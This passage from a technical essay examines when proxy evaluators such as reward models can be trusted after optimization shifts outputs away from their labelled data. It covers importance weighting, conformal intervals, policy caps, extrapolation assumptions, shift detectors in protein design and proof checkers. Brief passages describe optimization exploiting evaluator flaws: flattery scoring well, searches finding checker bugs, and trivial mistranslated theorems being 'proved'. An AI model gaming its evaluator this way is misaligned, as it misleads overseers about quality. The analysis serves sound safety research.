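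The cost is precision, because most of the estimate now rests on 100 long answers. A common measure of this loss is the effective sample size,

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

The 1,000 answers have an effective sample size of 360, so the weighted estimate is about as precise as one from 360 labelled new answers. In large samples, the effective sample size is the number of examples divided by 1 + χ², which is 2.78 here. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) gives sufficient and necessary sample sizes in terms of χ².

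Reweighting shrinks the effective sample size much more in the running example. Developers can calculate best-of-n's density ratios without new labels, because the ratios depend only on how the proxy ranks an answer. But 1,000 labelled answers from the base policy have an effective sample size of only about 190 for best-of-10, 20 for best-of-100 and 2 for best-of-1,000.

For best-of-1,000, each worthless answer has a weight of 632. A sample of 1,000 base-policy answers has a 37% chance of containing no worthless answers, which gives a weighted error rate of 0%, and a 37% chance of containing one, which gives the correct rate of 63%. Two worthless answers give an estimate of 126%. The estimates are right on average, but a developer with only one sample can't tell how far off the estimate is.

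### How many old examples are enough?

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that an accurate weighted estimate needs roughly e^KL old examples, where KL is the KL divergence of the target from the source. This holds when the logarithm of the density ratio stays fairly close to its average under the target. The estimate will probably be close with many more examples than that, but with far fewer it will probably be far off for some quantities.

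In the earlier example of a 500-word answer, 1 + χ² is 1.02 for each word. The KL divergence is then about 0.01 per word, or 5 for the whole answer, so about 150 old answers might be enough, compared with about 20,000 under the chi-squared criterion. But reward models are trained on pairs of answers, and the density ratios of the two answers multiply. That doubles the KL divergence to 10 and raises the requirement to about 22,000 pairs. At a KL divergence of 20 per answer, the requirement is 485 million even for single answers.

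The two criteria differ because a few huge weights dominate chi-squared but not KL, and *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) notes that the gap can be arbitrarily large. KL is the better guide to typical behaviour, but it can miss a rare flaw. For the feature that went from one answer in a million to one in a hundred, the KL divergence was only 0.08, so e^KL was about 1.

Chatterjee and Diaconis have a separate theorem for this situation. To estimate how often a particular kind of output occurs, to within a small percentage of the true rate, developers need about e^KL examples, where the KL divergence is calculated from only the new outputs of that kind. In the example, that is about a million.

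Developers may not notice that they have too few examples. Chatterjee and Diaconis show that the usual check, estimating the variance of the weighted average from the sample itself, is unsound. For any tolerance, there is a sample size by which the estimated variance will probably fall below it, whatever the two distributions are. In one of their examples, each input consists of 100 yes-or-no choices, and the chance of a yes rises from 50% to 70%. The estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small up to a million samples, even when the actual error was large.

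They suggest checking the heaviest example's share of the total weight instead. If one example in 1,000 has a fifth of the weight, the estimate is clearly unreliable. But they give a counterexample in which half of the target's probability is on one output that the source rarely produces. Until that output appears in the sample, all the weights are equal and the check doesn't reveal the problem. The same is true of the feature that starts at one in a million. A sample of 4,000 old answers will almost certainly not include it, so the effective sample size will appear to be 4,000.

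### Error bounds with weights

Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, began studying the method because it sometimes failed in practice. For a fixed evaluator and m labelled old examples, they prove that with probability 1 − δ,

new error ≤ weighted error + 2M·log(1/δ)/(3m) + √(2(1 + χ²)·log(1/δ)/m),

where M is the largest weight. With 2,000 labelled answers and 95% confidence, the last two terms add about 14 percentage points for best-of-10 and 49 for best-of-100. For best-of-1,000 they add more than 100, so the bound is useless. Without any shift, they would add about 6.

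Cortes and colleagues also describe cases where the weights have no maximum. Suppose old and new inputs both follow normal distributions centred on zero, but the new ones have ten times the standard deviation. In a sample of m old inputs, the most extreme one has a weight of around m^0.99, when all the weights together should add up to about m. One or two points therefore decide which evaluator looks best, even though the old inputs lie in the middle of the new ones. In an experiment with two-dimensional data, the weighted method still had an error rate near 50% with 5,000 training points when the old clusters had 0.3 times the standard deviation of the new ones. When the ratio was 0.75, it learned fairly quickly.

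A common fix is to cap the largest weights, which makes the estimate steadier but biased. In the same kind of experiment, capping made no difference until it affected the top 1% of weights, and then it made the results worse. Capping can do harm because it reduces the influence of the old examples that most resemble the new outputs. Grouping examples with similar weights and giving each one the group's average weight worked better.

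### Retraining a reward model with weights

Weights can also change how a reward model learns. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) applies Shimodaira's analysis of misspecified models to language models. If no reward model in the available class matches people's preferences exactly, some error is unavoidable. Training will leave it on outputs the base policy rarely produces, because errors there add little to the average loss. Once the policy has changed, a different compromise would be better. More data from the base policy only makes the reward model converge on the old compromise, just as more data would not have corrected the slope of Shimodaira's straight line.

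To find the right compromise for the current policy, Ackermann and colleagues weight each labelled pair by the product of its two answers' density ratios. Ideally they would retrain the reward model after every policy update, but that would take too much computing, so they work in stages:

1. Train a reward model on labelled pairs from the base policy, and optimize the policy against it for 100,000 training samples.
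2. Calculate how likely the new policy is to produce each answer in the old pairs, and retrain the reward model with the resulting weights.
3. Continue optimizing, with the KL penalty now measured from the latest policy instead of the base policy.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 if there is to be another stage.

The old labels are the only ones used throughout. With N labelled pairs, a maximum weight of W and a maximum loss of C, the weighted reward model's expected loss on the new policy's pairs exceeds the best possible loss by at most

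4W·ℜ + W·C·√((2/N)·ln(2/δ)),

with probability 1 − δ. Here ℜ is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how easily the class of reward models can fit random noise. Both terms shrink to zero as N grows, provided W stays fixed. But W can be very large. Ackermann and colleagues used 278,496 pairs. If C is 1, the second term alone reaches 0.69 at a W of about 135, and 0.69 is the loss of a reward model that gives every answer the same score. Because a pair's weight is the product of two ratios, answers need to become only about 12 times as likely for this to happen.

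The method was tested on summaries of Reddit posts and on short chatbot answers, with an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the gold model. The table gives the percentage of answers that the gold model scored above the dataset's reference answers.

| Task and policy | Before optimization | DPO | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Two stages | Three stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 17.8 | 43.7 | 62.9 | 71.4 | 73.6 |
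| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 31.6 | 76.1 | 80.5 | 87.7 | 89.6 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 28.1 | 64.8 | 47.3 | 63.4 | 75.4 |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 27.5 | 70.3 | 64.9 | 78.6 | 79.8 |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 12.5 | 12.4 | 21.3 | 25.3 | 24.5 |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 39.3 | 67.6 | 66.1 | 68.5 | 69.5 |

The staged method beat ordinary reinforcement learning in every comparison, by a lot on summaries and by 2 to 4 points on chat. Only the first row averages several runs. The staged method also did better when GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold model as both labeller and judge, with a win rate of 70.4% after three stages against 57.0% for ordinary reinforcement learning. The staged method took about 19% more computing time.

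It is less clear that the weights deserve the credit. Raw weights would have been far too uneven, so Ackermann and colleagues raised each one to the power 0.001. After that, a pair that had become a million times as likely would count only 1.4% more than a pair whose probability hadn't changed, and a second adjustment reduced this to about 0.2%. Their language-model experiments were therefore much closer to equal weighting than to the method in the theorem. (They did use raw weights in a toy problem with two-dimensional actions, where three stages got close to the best policy.)

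In a single run on summaries, changing the KL penalty to measure distance from the latest policy, while keeping the same reward model, raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% with two stages and 71.7% with three, so about two thirds of the three-stage gain came from the new penalty. The rest could come from the weights, from retraining the reward model, or from chance, and the comparison didn't include a reward model retrained without weights. The experiments are good evidence that optimizing in stages helps, but only weak evidence that importance weighting can repair a reward model for long answers.

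### Conformal prediction

An error bar doesn't correct the proxy, but it could at least warn users when a score is unreliable. Conformal prediction produces error bars from old examples without assuming anything about how the proxy works. In its simplest form, for 90% intervals, it goes like this:

1. Set aside 99 labelled examples that played no part in training the proxy.
2. Calculate the proxy's error on each, meaning the size of the gap between its score and the true value.
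3. Sort the errors and take the 90th smallest.
4. For a new output, report the proxy's score plus or minus that error.

If the new output comes from the same distribution as the 99, its error is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100, so there is a 90% chance that it is no larger than the 90th smallest of the others. This guarantees coverage, the frequency with which intervals contain the true value, only as an average over all outputs. The intervals could contain the true value for every short answer and miss it for most long ones.

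In the running example, nearly all the errors are zero, so the interval is just the score. It contains the true quality of 99.9% of the base policy's answers but only 37% of the answers that best-of-1,000 returns. *C-GRPO* (2026), which builds conformal calibration into the training of language models, proves that coverage falls by at most the total variation distance between the old and new distributions. For best-of-10, that distance can be as high as 0.70, which would leave guaranteed coverage of 20%.

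Weighting restores the guarantee. Each old error gets a weight proportional to its density ratio. The new output is weighted the same way, and the method treats its unknown error as infinite. The interval then extends just far enough to cover errors with 90% of the total weight. If the new output has more than 10% of the weight, the interval is infinite.

With 2,000 labelled answers whose weights add up to about 2,000, the 90% interval for an answer runs from 0 to 1, the whole range of possible quality, when that answer has become more than 222 times as likely. Such intervals contain the true quality but give the user no information about it. No answer passes this threshold under best-of-100, but about 78% of the returned answers do under best-of-1,000, including all the worthless ones. To rule out such intervals, developers need about nine times as many labels as the largest density ratio.

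### When a model chooses its own test inputs

The weighted method assumes that the new distribution doesn't depend on the old examples used for calibration. Keeping those examples out of training makes this true, but researchers who have only a hundred labels may need all of them for training. In *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022) study this situation in protein engineering, where an engineer measures some proteins, trains a model on them, and uses the model to propose a better one. Fannjiang and colleagues call this feedback covariate shift because the training data influence which protein comes next, while the relationship between a protein and its properties stays fixed.

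Ordinary density ratios are no longer enough. Conformal prediction involves checking whether the new protein's error would look out of place among the old ones, as if the new protein had been in the training data and an old one had been the proposal. But a model trained on that different data would have made different proposals. Fannjiang and colleagues therefore calculate each old protein's weight from a model trained without that protein and with the new one included. They repeat this for every value the new protein might have. With 384 training proteins and 111 possible values, one interval would require training over 42,000 models. For ridge regression, a standard linear method, a shortcut reduces this to 385.

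Their first experiment used 8,192 related proteins whose fluorescence is known. They trained a linear model on 96, 192 or 384 of them, then picked a new protein with probability proportional to e^(λ × predicted brightness). The optimal policy for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty follows the same rule, with 1/β in place of λ, so a higher λ means stronger optimization.

In 2,000 trials per setting, the 90% intervals for blue fluorescence contained the measured value between about 90% and 92.4% of the time. They were therefore about as narrow as valid intervals could be. Yet with 96 training proteins, many intervals covered the dataset's entire range of brightness once λ reached 4, and with 192 proteins, the same happened at λ = 6.

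Wide intervals can still help a designer decide when to stop. For red fluorescence, the model's predicted brightness kept rising as λ increased. But beyond λ = 2, the share of intervals entirely above the brightness of a known parent protein fell. A designer who looked only at the predictions would have kept optimizing.

The second experiment used a neural network and more than 8 million labelled sequences to study the shells of viruses used in gene therapy. With that much data, Fannjiang and colleagues could set aside 10,000 sequences for calibration. Coverage was again very close to 90%. Almost no intervals were infinite up to λ = 4, but at λ = 7 more than 17% of the designed sequences had infinite intervals. To simulate the designs, the team filtered 990,000 old sequences to match the new distribution, which left several thousand at λ = 1 but sometimes fewer than ten at λ = 7.

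### Many rounds of feedback

Real searches usually have many rounds, with each round's results going into the next round's training data. Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024) prove in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* that valid intervals exist even then. Their method computes the probability of each order in which the observed examples could have arrived, then weights each example by the probability that it arrived last.

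The number of possible orders of the data grows factorially, so the general method cannot be run in practice. For searches with repeated feedback, much of the calculation cancels out, but with 32 starting examples the fifth round still needs about 52 million terms. Prinster and colleagues therefore approximate the weights using only the most recent rounds. Using two rounds reduces the calculation to about 1,300 terms, but the exact guarantee no longer applies.

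In tests over five rounds of protein design, the approximation kept coverage above the target, while ordinary conformal prediction and the single-round method both fell below it. With a neural network as the predictor, looking back three or four rounds was enough for ten rounds of design. The method also maintained coverage through 70 rounds of active learning. But with the neural network some intervals were infinite, which Prinster and colleagues take as a sign that the search was too aggressive.

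### Limiting the policy instead of widening the interval

If an aggressive search leads to useless intervals, it could instead stay where the intervals are informative. Stanton, Maddox and Wilson (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization with Conformal Prediction Sets*, tried this for searches that use a statistical model to choose the next experiment. They steered the search towards regions where the density ratios allow valid intervals. In many of their tests, this improved coverage without slowing the search. They acknowledge that the formal guarantee no longer applies once the search begins collecting its own data.

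Exact weights for repeated feedback give valid intervals for a policy that someone has already fixed, but choosing a policy because its intervals look good invalidates those intervals. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this choice. Developers start with a policy they know is safe, an optimized policy they haven't tested, and a tolerance, such as failures in at most 5% of outputs. The method caps how many times more likely any output can be than it was under the safe policy. It then weights labelled outputs from the safe policy to estimate the failure rate for each cap.

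The method starts with the strictest cap and loosens it only while the estimate for every cap tried so far, adjusted upwards for caution, stays within the tolerance. Simply picking the loosest cap with an acceptable estimate would favour caps whose estimates were too low by luck, a problem known as the optimizer's curse. The system then draws outputs and rejects some to keep within the cap. Developers can change the tolerance without retraining the system.

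In the running example, suppose developers have 1,000 labelled answers from the base policy, none of them worthless, and as a precaution count the next answer as a failure. With a 5% tolerance, the cap can then be about 52, and worthless answers could make up to about 5.2% of the outputs. If the sample contains one worthless answer, the cap drops to about 26 and the limit to about 2.6%. The guarantee is an average over possible samples, so a single run can slightly exceed the tolerance. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) is about a stronger guarantee that would hold in nearly every run, for policies that keep learning from their own data.

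Prinster and colleagues tested their policy caps on active learning and on the design of biological sequences. In sequence design, moderate caution improved the search by reducing the number of evaluations wasted on sequences that couldn't be made. For medical question answering, they used a related method that sets a threshold for which claims to keep in an answer. It controlled the share of false claims more tightly than existing methods and kept more of the true ones. The policy caps work by preventing large shifts, so they can't certify a policy whose value comes from doing something the safe policy almost never did.

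### What the corrections depend on

All these methods need density ratios. Protein engineers often know both distributions exactly, because they designed them. Developers of language models can calculate the ratios if they still have the model that wrote the old answers, but they can't do so for a public dataset whose answers came from unknown models. Estimating a ratio from samples is hardest for features that are rare in the old data, where it matters most. Someone with 4,000 old answers can't tell whether a feature that appears in none of them occurs in one answer in 100,000 or one in a million, and the two possibilities give density ratios that differ by a factor of ten.

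Reweighting also requires the old distribution to cover the new outputs. Language models always do so in principle, as Ackermann and colleagues note. This makes the weights finite, but the dataset may still contain none of the relevant answers. With evolutionary search, there may be no old examples to weight.

Finally, the correct verdict on each output must stay the same. The probability that people prefer one answer to another appears in both the old and the new distribution, so it cancels out of the weights. If labellers start marking down flattery, the weights won't change, and flattery will still score well on the weighted data. The earlier example in which reweighting did harm violated either this assumption or the coverage assumption, depending on the version.

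## What could justify trust on outputs unlike any that were tested?

Reweighting and error bars both need old examples that resemble the new outputs. Novelty search, a kind of evolutionary search, moves away from such examples by design. It rewards candidates for differing from everything tried so far, regardless of how well they do the task. Lehman and Stanley (2011) used it in *Abandoning Objectives* to evolve neural networks that steer a simulated robot through a maze.

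They described each robot's behaviour by where it stopped. A robot's novelty score is the average distance from its stopping point x to the k nearest stopping points, μ₁ to μ_k, among the current robots and an archive of earlier ones:

novelty(x) = (1/k) · Σᵢ dist(x, μᵢ).

The networks with the highest scores produce the next generation. For comparison, Lehman and Stanley ran the same evolutionary algorithm but scored networks by a proxy for progress, which was how close the robot stopped to the goal. The harder of their two mazes had dead ends near the goal, so the proxy rewarded robots for getting stuck in them. Novelty search solved this maze in 39 of 40 runs, compared with 3 for search guided by the proxy and 4 for random selection.

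Novelty search could afford to ignore the proxy because every robot actually ran the maze, and the program checked whether it had stopped within five units of the goal. Even the strangest robot got a correct verdict, which a learned evaluator couldn't promise. Novelty isn't worth much by itself, either. When Lehman and Stanley removed two of the outer walls, robots could earn high scores by wandering off in new directions, and novelty search solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs. (The proxy did no better, with 2 of 100.)

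### Density ratios for unprecedented outputs

Suppose a maze has 100 squares and every labelled robot stopped in one of 60 of them. Novelty search will favour robots that stop in the other 40, where the density ratios are infinite, which makes the chi-squared bound on the proxy's error infinite too.

Language models avoid infinite density ratios because they give nearly every text some probability, but the ratios can still be too large for the bound to guarantee anything in practice. Suppose the base policy produces a certain kind of answer with probability 10^−50, and the optimized policy produces it 1% of the time. The density ratio is 10^48 and the chi-squared divergence is at least 10^46, so the bound multiplies the old root-mean-square error by at least 10^23. For the bound to be 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the mean squared error on old answers would have to be at most 10^−48. Even if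 developers found no errors, they would need about 3 × 10^48 labelled answers to establish that with 95% confidence.

Trust in such outputs therefore has to come from somewhere other than overlap with past data.

### Assuming that quality changes gradually

One natural assumption is that similar outputs have similar quality. Let v(x) be the true quality of a new output x, and s(x) its proxy score. Let x′ be the most similar output that people have labelled, at a distance d from x, and suppose quality changes by at most L per unit of distance. Then v(x) and v(x′) differ by at most L·d. The proxy's error splits into two parts,

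s(x) − v(x) = [s(x) − v(x′)] + [v(x′) − v(x)],

and the triangle inequality gives

|s(x) − v(x)| ≤ |s(x) − v(x′)| + L·d.

Developers can calculate the first term without new labels, because they know the new score and the old verdict.

For example, suppose quality depends only on length and changes by at most 0.1 for every hundred words. The longest labelled answer has 500 words and a quality of 0.7. An answer of 800 words then has a quality between 0.4 and 1.0. If the proxy scores it 0.95, the proxy could be overrating it by as much as 0.55. At 1,200 words the range covers the full scale from 0 to 1, so the label no longer gives any information.

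This bound holds for each output separately, not just on average like the earlier ones, so it still holds if a search picked the output for its high score. It is poorly suited to novelty search, though. When k = 1 and every robot in the comparison set has a label, the novelty score equals the distance d, so the search selects for outputs where the bound is loosest.

Distances also tend to be large when outputs can vary in many ways. Suppose 100 independent yes-or-no features describe an answer, each equally likely to be present or absent. Among 2,000 labelled answers, the closest one to a new answer will typically differ from it in about 33 features. Reducing that to 17 would require around 150 billion labelled answers. At a distance of 33, the closest answer's label can determine the new answer's quality to within 0.1 only if no single feature changes quality by more than 0.003.

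The bigger difficulty is that nobody knows L. Old data can show that L is at least a certain size, because two labelled answers close together may differ a lot in quality, but not that it is no larger. In the earlier example where odd-length answers are bad and even-length ones are good, the labelled answers all have the same quality, so L looks like zero even though one extra word changes quality from 0 to 1. More realistically, adding the word "not" can turn correct medical advice into dangerous advice. If developers measure distance by counting changed words, L must be large enough to allow for this, which makes the bound useless after a single change.

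They could measure distance differently, perhaps by comparing a neural network's internal representations of the answers, which might put the two pieces of advice far apart. But the network learned its representations from old text, so they would still need to know whether its distances track quality for unprecedented answers. In *Towards Understanding Extrapolation*, Kong, Chen and colleagues (2024) likewise argue that the prospects for adapting to an input outside the old support depend on both the smoothness of the underlying data and the kind of shift.

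### Assuming a form for the truth

A stronger assumption is that the true relationship belongs to some restricted family of functions. *Engression* (Shen and Meinshausen, 2023) compares families by their extrapolation uncertainty, which is the most that two functions in a family can differ at inputs up to a distance δ outside the old support if they agree everywhere inside it.

Two linear functions that agree on the old inputs also agree on new ones, if the old inputs are varied enough to determine the line. If the functions' slopes never exceed L, they can differ by up to 2Lδ at a distance δ from the old inputs, since one could rise as fast as possible while the other falls. (With L = 0.1 and δ = 3, this gives the range of 0.6 in the example of the 800-word answer.) If the functions are only known to keep rising, there is no limit to how much they can differ, because developers who know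 only that longer answers are always better don't know how much better.

Additive functions are less restrictive than linear ones. Dong and Ma (2022), in *First Steps Toward Understanding the Extrapolation of Nonlinear Models to Unseen Domains*, study functions of the form

f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …,

where each part can be any function of its own feature or group of features. They prove that such models can extrapolate to new combinations under two conditions. The distribution of each feature, or group, must stay roughly the same, and the features must not be too closely tied together in the old data. Even a two-layer neural network has no such guarantee without further assumptions about the shift.

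Suppose developers have labelled the quality of short plain answers as 0.5, short technical answers as 0.6, and long plain answers as 0.7. Being technical adds 0.1 and being long adds 0.2, so an additive model predicts 0.8 for long technical answers, even though nobody has seen one. If every technical answer in the old data had been long and every plain one short, the developers couldn't have separated the two effects. And if long technical answers are unreadable, the estimate is wrong, and the developers couldn't tell that from the three old labels. The theorem applies better to a search that recombines familiar features than to one that pushes a single feature to new extremes.

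In *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions*, Šola, Shen and Bühlmann (2026) allow some interactions between features. They want to predict the effects of drug combinations from data in which each patient sample received only one drug. They prove that the effects of all combinations within each drug's tested range can be recovered if the interactions and the noise have a particular form. Their neural-network implementation doesn't enforce all the theorem's assumptions. They also note that it is hard to tell from single-drug data alone whether the method is sensitive to the chosen number of interaction terms, and they recommend checking this on a test set.

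Shen and Meinshausen's method, engression, can use noise to extrapolate a rising curve. The usual statistical model is Y = g(X) + η, where the noise η shifts each label up or down. If the labelled answers have at most 500 words, the data under this model contain no information about g beyond 500 words. Engression instead assumes that Y = g(X + η), where the noise shifts the input, as if the recorded lengths were wrong. If they were wrong by up to 100 words, some answers recorded at 500 words would have the quality of 600-word answers, so the spread of their labels would contain information about the curve up to 600 words.

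To use that information, engression fits the whole distribution of Y at each X instead of only its average. Shen and Meinshausen prove that with unlimited data it recovers g exactly up to the largest old input plus the largest noise value, which is 600 words in this example. More noise would let developers extrapolate further. The proof requires g to be smooth, nonlinear and always rising or always falling, and the noise to be symmetric and actually added to the input before g is applied. If the slope is also at most 0.1 per hundred words, the uncertainty about the median quality of 800-word answers is 0.2, compared with 0.3 for ordinary regression.

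Shen and Meinshausen also work out what happens when the noise assumption is false. If the true function is quadratic with ordinary noise, and the data cover only two values of X, engression approaches the straight line that meets the true curve at those two values. For example, if the true function is x + x² and the data are at 1 and 2, the line gives 18 at x = 5, but the correct value is 30. They see the line as a useful fallback, since ordinary regression can be wrong by any amount away from the observed values. That is fair, but a user would get a single definite prediction with no sign that the assumption had failed.

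Engression doesn't look promising for reward models. Disagreement between labellers seems closer to noise in their verdicts than noise in the answers they judge, and qualities such as length usually improve an answer only up to a point.

The reward model may also have the wrong form far from its training data. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* shows that simple feedforward networks with ReLU units, a common type, quickly become linear along any direction from the origin, so they fail to extrapolate most nonlinear functions. They can provably learn a linear function if the training data are diverse enough. Designers can sometimes exploit this by building the nonlinear part of a task into the network. For instance, a network for finding shortest paths can handle larger maps if its designers build in the step of taking a minimum, because it then has mostly addition to learn.

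Large reward models may behave similarly, which would help explain why one might reward length without limit. Most of them have a more complicated architecture than the networks in the theorem, so this is only a plausible guess.

*Progression* (2024) points out that no single method of extrapolation is best for every application, because each method's assumptions hold only for some kinds of data. Old labels can rule out a form that fits them badly, but they can't confirm that one that fits well will continue to hold outside the tested range.

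### Relying on patterns from earlier shifts

Developers could look at how other models performed on new data instead of assuming a form. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller et al., 2021) compared many image classifiers' accuracy on familiar test data with their accuracy on shifted data, including new versions of standard benchmarks, satellite images and wildlife photographs. After the two accuracies were rescaled, the classifiers often fell close to a straight line, with higher accuracy on the old data corresponding to higher accuracy on the new. The pattern held across different architectures and amounts of training. This relationship is much tidier than the error bounds of domain adaptation suggest.

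The pattern has exceptions. Miller and colleagues found weaker correlations for some artificial image corruptions and for tissue slides from different hospitals. In 2022, Teney and colleagues reported real datasets on which the relationship was reversed, so the model that was most accurate on old data was a worse choice for new data. They argued that earlier studies could have missed such cases because of which models those studies compared.

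To draw the line, somebody has to label new data and test several models on it. The line then helps to predict how accurate another model will be on the same new data. It is little help under a different shift, and each further round of optimization is a different shift. A strong correlation also doesn't mean high accuracy, because every model on the line could be much less accurate on the new data than on the old.

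The reward models that Razin and colleagues compared also broke the pattern. The most accurate one on the public dataset was the least accurate on the policy's own answers. The models differed in their training data, which could explain the reversal. For developers choosing between two reward models trained in the same way, accuracy on past data is probably still a reasonable guide, at least under mild optimization.

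### Predicting new functions in proteins

Protein engineers often want a protein to do something that no known protein does. In the perspective article *Is novelty predictable?*, Fannjiang and Listgarten (2023) explain that a search for new properties has to look away from the training data, and that is where a learned model is least trustworthy. The difficulty depends on how new the property is. Existing models may be able to predict a protein that melts at a temperature one degree higher, while one that catalyses an entirely new reaction is much harder to predict.

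They suggest building in biological knowledge that doesn't come from the training set. For instance, there is evidence that the effects of single mutations account for most of a protein's properties, while interactions between many mutations are rare and usually weaker. This is close to the additive form in Dong and Ma's theorem, but here the form has independent evidence. Models based on physics may also keep roughly the same accuracy everywhere, even if learned models are more accurate near the training data. A combined model could then rely more on physics further from that data.

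Engineers also use Bayesian models, whose uncertainty tends to grow with distance from the training data. Fannjiang and Listgarten note that these models have worked well in several protein projects, but that their uncertainty estimates depend on the user's prior beliefs and generally are not guaranteed to be correct. They consider conformal intervals more suitable for choosing a design algorithm than for deciding about an individual protein, because the intervals' guarantee holds only on average.

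In *Beyond the training set*, Damani, Brookes and colleagues (2023) recorded how a model's predictions failed during a search. They allowed changes to a stretch of 63 amino acids in the shell of a virus that delivers gene therapies. One model predicted whether a modified virus would assemble properly, and another how well it would deliver genes into cells. An evolutionary algorithm then searched for high predicted delivery among sequences that the first model predicted would assemble. It ran for 15 rounds from each of nine starting sequences.

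Damani and colleagues made and measured about 5,000 sequences from all stages of the search, whereas engineers would normally make only the final designs. The delivery model had a low error on randomly held-out training data. During the search, its predictions kept rising, but its error also rose dramatically. By the later rounds, most of the designs no longer worked as viruses, although all of them had passed the assembly model.

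### Detecting when to stop trusting a model

Damani and colleagues then tested a simple warning system. They trained a classifier to distinguish the original training sequences from the ones that the search had designed, which requires no measurements of the designs. If the classifier gives a sequence a probability ρ of being a design, and it saw equal numbers of both kinds, then

ρ / (1 − ρ)

estimates the sequence's density ratio. A probability of 0.9 means a ratio of 9. This is the same idea as the classifier test for measuring how far two distributions differ, except that it gives a separate warning score for each output.

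The scores rose steadily over the search, as did the delivery model's error. The scores also separated working viruses from failed ones better than a common alternative, which is to train several models and measure how much their predictions disagree. Models trained on the same sequences can easily make the same mistake on a new one.

To test whether the scores could improve decisions, Damani and colleagues discarded designs with scores above a cutoff and picked the 100 with the highest predicted delivery from the rest. They then calculated the gap between the best measured delivery among those 100 and the best in the whole set. Filtering by the classifier's scores consistently left a smaller gap than filtering by disagreement, and in several cases it left none. As the cutoff was loosened, the gap eventually grew again because failed designs with high predictions displaced good ones.

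Damani and colleagues could see which cutoffs worked because they had already measured every design. They leave the choice of cutoff to the user's tolerance for risk, but an engineer using the method for the first time would have to choose without those measurements. Their main evidence comes from one region of one virus, though they got similar results in a simulated protein-folding task.

A density ratio is also only an indirect sign of error. It depends on how often the search produces an output as well as how rare that output was in the training data, though only the rarity should matter. Damani and colleagues argue that this usually makes little difference in practice. But even a perfect measure of rarity would not distinguish a good new design from a useless one.

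In the running example, best-of-1,000 makes the worthless answers 632 times as likely as before, and no ordinary answer becomes more than about 368 times as likely. A detector with exact density ratios and a cutoff of 500 would therefore discard exactly the worthless answers. But if those answers were perfect instead, their ratios would be the same, and the detector would discard the best answers available. Developers can use detection to decide when to stop relying on the proxy, but they need some other way to find out how good the flagged outputs are.

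### Proof checkers

For some tasks, people can build an evaluator that is right about every output it accepts. A proof checker, such as the programming language Lean's, reads a proof written in a formal language and accepts it only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier results by fixed rules. Logicians can justify those rules for all possible proofs at once, so nobody needs to assume that a new proof resembles earlier ones.

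Optimizing against a correct proof checker is safe in a way that optimizing against a reward model is not. Suppose a language model writes a valid proof of a theorem once in 10,000 attempts. With 100,000 attempts, it has a 99.995% chance of producing at least one valid proof, and the checker rejects all the invalid ones, however persuasive they look. Evolutionary search could produce a proof unlike any human proof, and if the checker accepted it, we could be just as certain that it was valid.

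The checker is still software, and if it had a bug, a strong search might find it. Developers limit this risk by keeping the part that verifies proofs small, and they can run the same proof through a second, independently written checker. These precautions rest on ordinary engineering evidence, but that evidence has to cover only one program instead of an endless variety of outputs.

The checker can't establish that the formal statement matches what somebody meant. Suppose a company wants a program that sorts lists, and asks for a proof that the program's output is always in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, and the checker would be right to accept the proof. The company also needed to require that the output contain the same items as the input. The formal statement is itself a proxy, and a search for the easiest provable program would soon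 find one that satisfies the statement without doing what the company wanted.

When people write the formal statement themselves, checking it is a much smaller problem than validating a reward model. The statement doesn't change during the search, so a careful reading beforehand applies to every proof the search might find. But nobody knows how to write such a statement for a helpful answer or a good story.

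The problem grows further if an AI system also writes the formal statements. Suppose a system translates 10,000 mathematical problems into formal language, and 1% of the translations are mistakes that make the problem trivial. A prover then solves all of the trivial ones but only 5% of the faithful ones. About 17% of the proved statements will be mistranslations, even though every proof is valid. A check of randomly chosen translations would put the error rate at about 1%, so people would need to check the statements that the prover solved.
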